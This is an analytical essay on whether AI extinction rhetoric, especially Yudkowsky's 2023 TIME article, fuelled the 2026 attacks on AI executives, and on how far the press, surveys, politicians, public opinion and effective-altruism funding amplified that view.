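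Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that fear of extinction drove Kirchner. In a 2024 podcast, he said that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will be dead soon. In a press release for the day he vanished, he said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved. Weiss-Blatt also deserves credit for foresight. In December 2024, she asked on Twitter whether the movement was "creating the next Unabomber" and used one of Kirchner's remarks as an illustration.

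Weiss-Blatt does not mention the TIME article in her piece or show that Kirchner had read it. Yudkowsky appears in the piece as another writer's example of the people who set the movement's tone, and in a footnote about his book. She writes that Stop AI took its methods from climate groups such as Just Stop Oil.

### The attacks of 2026

The case of Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was twenty, is more closely connected to Yudkowsky. According to prosecutors, on 10 April 2026 he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. Nobody was hurt. RealClearMarkets, citing the indictment, reports that he admitted trying to kill Altman and was carrying a list of names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

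Moreno-Gama had also been reading Yudkowsky, and according to RealClearMarkets, he became what he called a "crusader" after reading such critics of AI. The column gives as an example Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die", a phrase from the TIME article, but does not report that Moreno-Gama read it there. Moreno-Gama also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how powerful AI would soon become, so if the sources of his fear share the blame, Amodei does too.

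Goldman's report gives some evidence against the idea that activist groups led him to violence. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt by legal means, said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

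In *'Existential risk'*, a news report on the attacks, Weiss-Blatt said that talk of existential risk, rather than worries about jobs or the environment, had radicalised Moreno-Gama. That fits what is known of him, but it doesn't explain every attack that month. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a local datacenter project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Two days after the Molotov attack, police arrested two people over a shot near Altman's home, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had been aiming at him.

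Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. Tech Policy Press is closer to Weiss-Blatt's view and argues that fear of the end times can make people do things they otherwise would not. Its example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign began decades before the TIME article.

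What Moreno-Gama read is real evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim, but it cannot show how much the rhetoric raises the risk of violence, because a very large number of people have read the same warnings and attacked nobody. Measuring that would require comparing the rates of violence among people who accept the warnings and similar people who don't.

### Why he says lone attacks would fail

Yudkowsky's main reply to would-be attackers is that violence would not work. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI altogether, its researchers would join other companies, and Nvidia would go on selling every chip it could make. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research, he argues, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity. He says that doing something terrible does not help just because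 it is terrible, any more than killing puppies would cure a child's cancer.

A commenter under the essay pointed out that the puppies are a poor comparison, because someone who attacks Altman probably thinks that he has some influence on the race to build AI and that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky grants the "slightly more time", so his argument also depends on the public's reaction hurting his side more than a short delay would help it. He says that nonviolent movements succeed more often but cites no particular study. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research, was 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not work but only 40 per cent confident that it backfires. A third replied that violent groups that succeed tend to hide their violence afterwards, which would distort the record.

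Weiss-Blatt asked in Goldman's report how long "the people fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility. Yudkowsky agrees that leaders must ask their followers to behave, and says they do, but he doesn't think they should stop warning people because someone disturbed may react badly. He argues that no movement can control everyone who hears it. That is reasonable, but someone who tells the public that their children will probably die has more reason than most to keep repeating that violence would not help.

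In the essay, Yudkowsky addresses "impressionable young people" who see themselves as humanity's defenders. Some accelerationists had been taunting them online for not acting on their beliefs, and he tells them that their opponents taunt them because violence would hurt the cause. Someone who expects to die may listen to Yudkowsky on this but is unlikely to listen to Weiss-Blatt.

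## Whether the press amplified an extreme view

Weiss-Blatt blames editors as well as Yudkowsky. On the day she published her Techdirt essay in April 2023, she wrote on her blog that mass media "plays a key role in promoting AI Doomers". Over the next three years she expanded this into a larger argument that respected outlets chose extreme voices, that their coverage changed what the public and politicians thought, and that a well-funded movement was behind the coverage. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

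### What respected outlets published

In her essay, Weiss-Blatt complained that "prestige news outlets" had begun to exaggerate as tabloids do. Her two examples were Yudkowsky's article and a New York Times essay in which Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that AI would master us if we did not master it. She found the Daily Star's front-page headline "Attack of the psycho chatbot" funny, because everyone knows that tabloids exaggerate.

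Four weeks before the TIME article, Weiss-Blatt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) described ten ways the press frames AI, taken from a 2022 study by Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michaël Opgenhaffen. They range from the most hopeful, "Gate to Heaven", in which machines bring about a utopia, to the darkest, "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box", in which people lose control of AI and it threatens their existence. Milder frames include AI as an assistant at work and as a race between companies. She warned that the panic had not yet peaked, and Yudkowsky's article then fitted the Frankenstein frame exactly. But she also wrote that journalists used two favourable frames, AI as a helping hand and AI as social progress, about as often as the frightening one.

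Other research on the coverage is mixed. In her Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI. According to Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025), Samuel and colleagues analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that alarmist language in the news feeds fear out of proportion to what AI can do. But headlines alone can't show what readers came to believe. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* makes nearly the opposite complaint, though it acknowledges that early work on headlines about generative AI is closer to Weiss-Blatt's concern.

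TIME is her best example. Its cover story in February 2023 had already warned that future AIs "could potentially wipe out humanity". After Yudkowsky's article, the magazine published an opinion piece by Max Tegmark in April, then one by Dan Hendrycks and another by the researcher Katja Grace on the same day in May. Including Yudkowsky's, that made four pieces in nine weeks by people who feared extinction. The cover of 12 June read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite all of these in their 2024 primer, and she later wrote that the magazine had a "full-blown love affair with AI doomers".

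TIME also gave space to people who disagreed with Yudkowsky. Its September 2023 list of influential people in AI included him, LeCun, and two Princeton critics of exaggerated claims about AI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In February 2024 it published an interview in which LeCun rejected the idea that an intelligent system would want to take control. Both came months after Yudkowsky's article, and neither was a direct reply to him. A sample issue of TIME's AI newsletter, *In the Loop*, contrasts boosters who expect an end to disease with doomers who expect catastrophe. It also allows for "somewhere in between", but the contrast is still close to the choice between utopia and apocalypse that Weiss-Blatt dislikes.

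She is right that TIME gave fear of extinction a lot of room in the spring of 2023. The most likely reason is ordinary news judgement. Yudkowsky said the one-day deadline was meant to keep the piece topical, so the editors probably wanted a reaction to the open letter while people were talking about it. Frightening stories also attract more readers. An editor at the Guardian said in mid-2023 that its article on the worst AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its article on the best. Ryan Heath, a former Axios journalist whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed, was not surprised that the negative scenario gets more clicks, but he added that congratulating a company does not hold anyone to account.

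### False balance in "The AI Doc"

Weiss-Blatt's review of the documentary "The AI Doc", which opened in cinemas in March 2026, extends the argument to film. She accuses the directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, of false balance, presenting two views as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She objects, for example, that they put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky. She also says that they "sane-wash" him by leaving out his wild opinions.

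Weiss-Blatt's charge that the film sane-washes Yudkowsky is partly right. She fairly complains that viewers should have been told about the airstrike proposal in his TIME article. But by her own account, the film opens with the worst predictions and Yudkowsky calmly foretells the "abrupt extermination" of humanity, so viewers are unlikely to take him for a moderate.

False balance is harder to establish. The charge is fair when a programme gives a vaccine sceptic equal time with an immunologist, because research has settled the question. Roher and Tyrell also interviewed critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, enthusiasts such as Peter Diamandis, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of the reviewers Weiss-Blatt quotes complained that the film let both doomers and accelerationists make exaggerated predictions "with little pushback". Soft interviewing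 is a real fault, but the balance is false only if hardly any experts share the doomers' fear.

### How many researchers share the fear

The best-known evidence in 2023 was the 2022 survey whose small numbers Weiss-Blatt had criticized. She also objected to its question, which asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and gave no date. A researcher could answer ten per cent while thinking of machines that rule over living people centuries from now. This is a good objection, since journalists usually reported the answers as estimates of extinction alone.

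Weiss-Blatt also distrusted the people who ran the survey. Grace led it for AI Impacts, a project whose money passed through Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and Grace thought AI fairly likely to destroy humanity. Weiss-Blatt compared this to an anti-vaccine activist researching vaccine safety. Grace's views are a reason to check the work, but Weiss-Blatt checked the anonymised answers herself and reported no sign of tampering.

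In late 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent. This resolves the complaint about too few respondents but not the one about who replies, since only about 15 per cent of those contacted took part.

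A newer study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and can revise its estimates after seeing what the others think. The panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a ten per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and the panel was chosen rather than sampled at random from the field.

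These results count against Weiss-Blatt's picture of a tiny sect, but they don't support Yudkowsky's claim in TIME that many researchers expected everyone's death as "the most likely result" either. Someone who puts the chance at 5 or 10 per cent thinks survival is more likely. Few of the many researchers who take the danger seriously share his near certainty.

The signatures on the open letter are even weaker evidence. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed some early signatories in 2023, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that most of those interviewed did not envision the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". In April 2026 an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* still reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the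 whole species. That is compatible with the surveys, because a person can doubt that the danger is imminent and still give it a ten per cent chance in the long run.

The view may also have been less fringe in the AI industry than among the public. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka also mentions that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. If Habryka is right, Yudkowsky's ideas had reached the people building AI years before TIME printed them. By September 2026, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), many people who build AI worried that it could severely damage or destroy humanity, while most people found it only modestly useful. TIME brought the idea to readers who had never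 heard of LessWrong, but it was not the source of the idea's standing in the industry.

### From TIME to the White House

The article came up at the White House a day after it was published. On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI, as the open letter's signatories wanted. She pointed to a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" from the previous October. Doocy then cited an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good (White House, 2023).

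The room laughed. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said there was a "comprehensive process in place" and, after a few more exchanges, thanked him for the drama. The next reporter asked about an American journalist whom Russia had detained, and apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic".

Doocy named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, but Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* connected his question to the article by quoting it. At the briefing, Doocy mentioned the prediction of extinction but left out the airstrikes and the nuclear passage, the proposals that Weiss-Blatt considers the most extreme part.

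The press can amplify a view by making more people hear it or by making them take it more seriously. The briefing is good evidence that more people heard Yudkowsky's view, but poor evidence that they took it more seriously. The same is true of some of the headlines. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse". Yudkowsky had written that all biological life would die, but Mediaite added the robots. Mediaite and The Independent also both dated the briefing to Friday, a day late.

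Vice's headline on 31 March was "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". Yudkowsky had asked governments to accept "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, so the headline presented a risk he would accept as an outcome he preferred. Ranking nuclear war above advanced AI does follow from his premises, but the headline didn't show that his plan was meant to avoid both. The writer, Matthew Gault, was not an ally of Yudkowsky. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues borrow Gault's phrase about "inventing a monster" for their own criticism of such articles.

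Other writers did treat the article with respect. Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, cited it favourably on 20 April in an essay that compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden. In May, The New Yorker discussed its proposals as draconian measures that might be needed to avoid annihilation. Even an opponent, in RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), did not find Doocy's question funny, because he feared that dire warnings would lead governments to halt a useful technology. These examples support Weiss-Blatt's argument better than the briefing does.

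Yudkowsky told TIME later that year that "people listened", so he "doubled down". But he was describing his whole publicity campaign, not just the article.

### Effects on politicians

Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues claim that the panic pushed lawmakers towards harsh rules. As evidence, they count over 90 AI bills by the summer of 2023, and by April 2024 nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. These counts include AI bills of every kind, and legislators had many other reasons to write them once millions of people were using ChatGPT. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues also concede in the primer that most governments had not acted on the extreme proposals and that some lawmakers were responding to "risks more mundane", such as privacy.

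One of its examples gets the order of events wrong. The State Department paid $250,000 for a report that compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction, but it commissioned the report in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out and four months before Yudkowsky's article.

The best example in the primer is a British essay about human extinction. The investor Ian Hogarth published it in the Financial Times in April 2023, calling for governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". It was the paper's most-read story online that day, and in June the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, though the essay may not be why he got the job. Nobody has shown anything comparable for Yudkowsky's article, and no government adopted his moratorium.

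Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2024 that the movement had "shattered" the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can safely discuss. Fortune (2026) dated the change much later. It reported that September that talk of extinction had been largely absent from the Senate floor for years, and that senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were now showing that the window was open. Among the exceptions was Senator John Kennedy, who suggested at a hearing in May 2023 that deliberations should start from the assumption that AI wants to kill us. But if Fortune is broadly right, the articles of 2023 had less effect on American politics than Weiss-Blatt thought in 2024.

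### Effects on the public

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect of such headlines. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI, some about catastrophe, some about present harms such as bias and disinformation, and some about benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present harms.

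The experiment supports Weiss-Blatt's view that headlines can frighten people, but it contradicts her view that talk of extinction distracts them from real problems. Participants who read about catastrophe were still concerned about bias and disinformation. Such an experiment can't reproduce months of front-page coverage, though, and newspapers could still neglect present harms even if their readers don't.

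Fear of extinction also does little to make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Weiss-Blatt has welcomed results like these. In 2026 she wrote about another study, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, under the heading "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", according to Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing. She said that years of "human extinction" narratives had failed to resonate with the public. This is hard to reconcile with her December 2024 claim that doomers get strict regulation by scaring people, because fear can't explain the regulation if the public was never scared.

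The two positions are easier to reconcile if believing a warning is different from acting on it. A proposal for a message-testing project on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, describes a "mobilization gap": the AI safety movement's inability to turn passive concern into participation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll that shows this gap. Of 3,008 registered American voters questioned between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, while about 2 per cent did both.

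So the heading of her post is half wrong. Over a quarter of voters is a large audience for a supposedly fringe prediction, even if hardly any of them vote on it. The poll doesn't show where they got the idea. They might have read about it in a magazine, but they had also had three more years of news about AI, and decades of films before that. We could credit the press of 2023 only if the same question had been asked before and after the coverage, preferably with answers from people who had missed it.

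Weiss-Blatt could also argue that the coverage influenced politicians and their advisers rather than the public, since they read TIME and the Financial Times and can act without a mass movement behind them. The Hogarth case and her emphasis on lobbying fit this version, but it is a narrower claim than the "mass hysteria" she described in Freethink.

### The money

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt calculated that effective altruism had spent half a billion dollars on the "AI existential risk" ecosystem. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Her figure covers grants since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. She left out money for more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness and the labour market.

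A year later she put the total at $1.6 billion, about triple her earlier figure, mostly because she counted more things. About $665 million of it was a single cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Another $780 million or so came from Open Philanthropy, including its grants for "Global Catastrophic Risks" in general, which she considered another name for funding AI safety groups. The total also mixes what organisations had received with what they had spent, and a gift that the institute still had in the bank in 2023 could not have paid for any publicity that year.

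Some of the money did go into shaping what people hear. The Future of Life Institute gave Harris's Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for work that included "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that make animated explainers. By 2026 AI safety groups were also recruiting online content creators, according to the extract in Genetic Literacy Project. Weiss-Blatt now argues that studies of the press miss this organised work with creators, and she may be right that it matters more than opinion pages.

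None of this ties the money to the TIME article. Weiss-Blatt does not claim that a donor paid for it, placed it or asked the editors to run it, and Yudkowsky says he had a one-day deadline, which would have left little time for a campaign. The nearest connection is that Open Philanthropy had given several million dollars before 2023 to MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Most think tanks rely on similar funding to get their people into newspapers.

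In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt asks journalists to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. TIME's note on Yudkowsky named him and his institute, MIRI, but didn't mention the rationalist movement or MIRI's donors, which it could have done in one more sentence. The same rule would apply to Weiss-Blatt's own primer, whose publisher, the Abundance Institute, also has donors and a view about how much governments should regulate AI.
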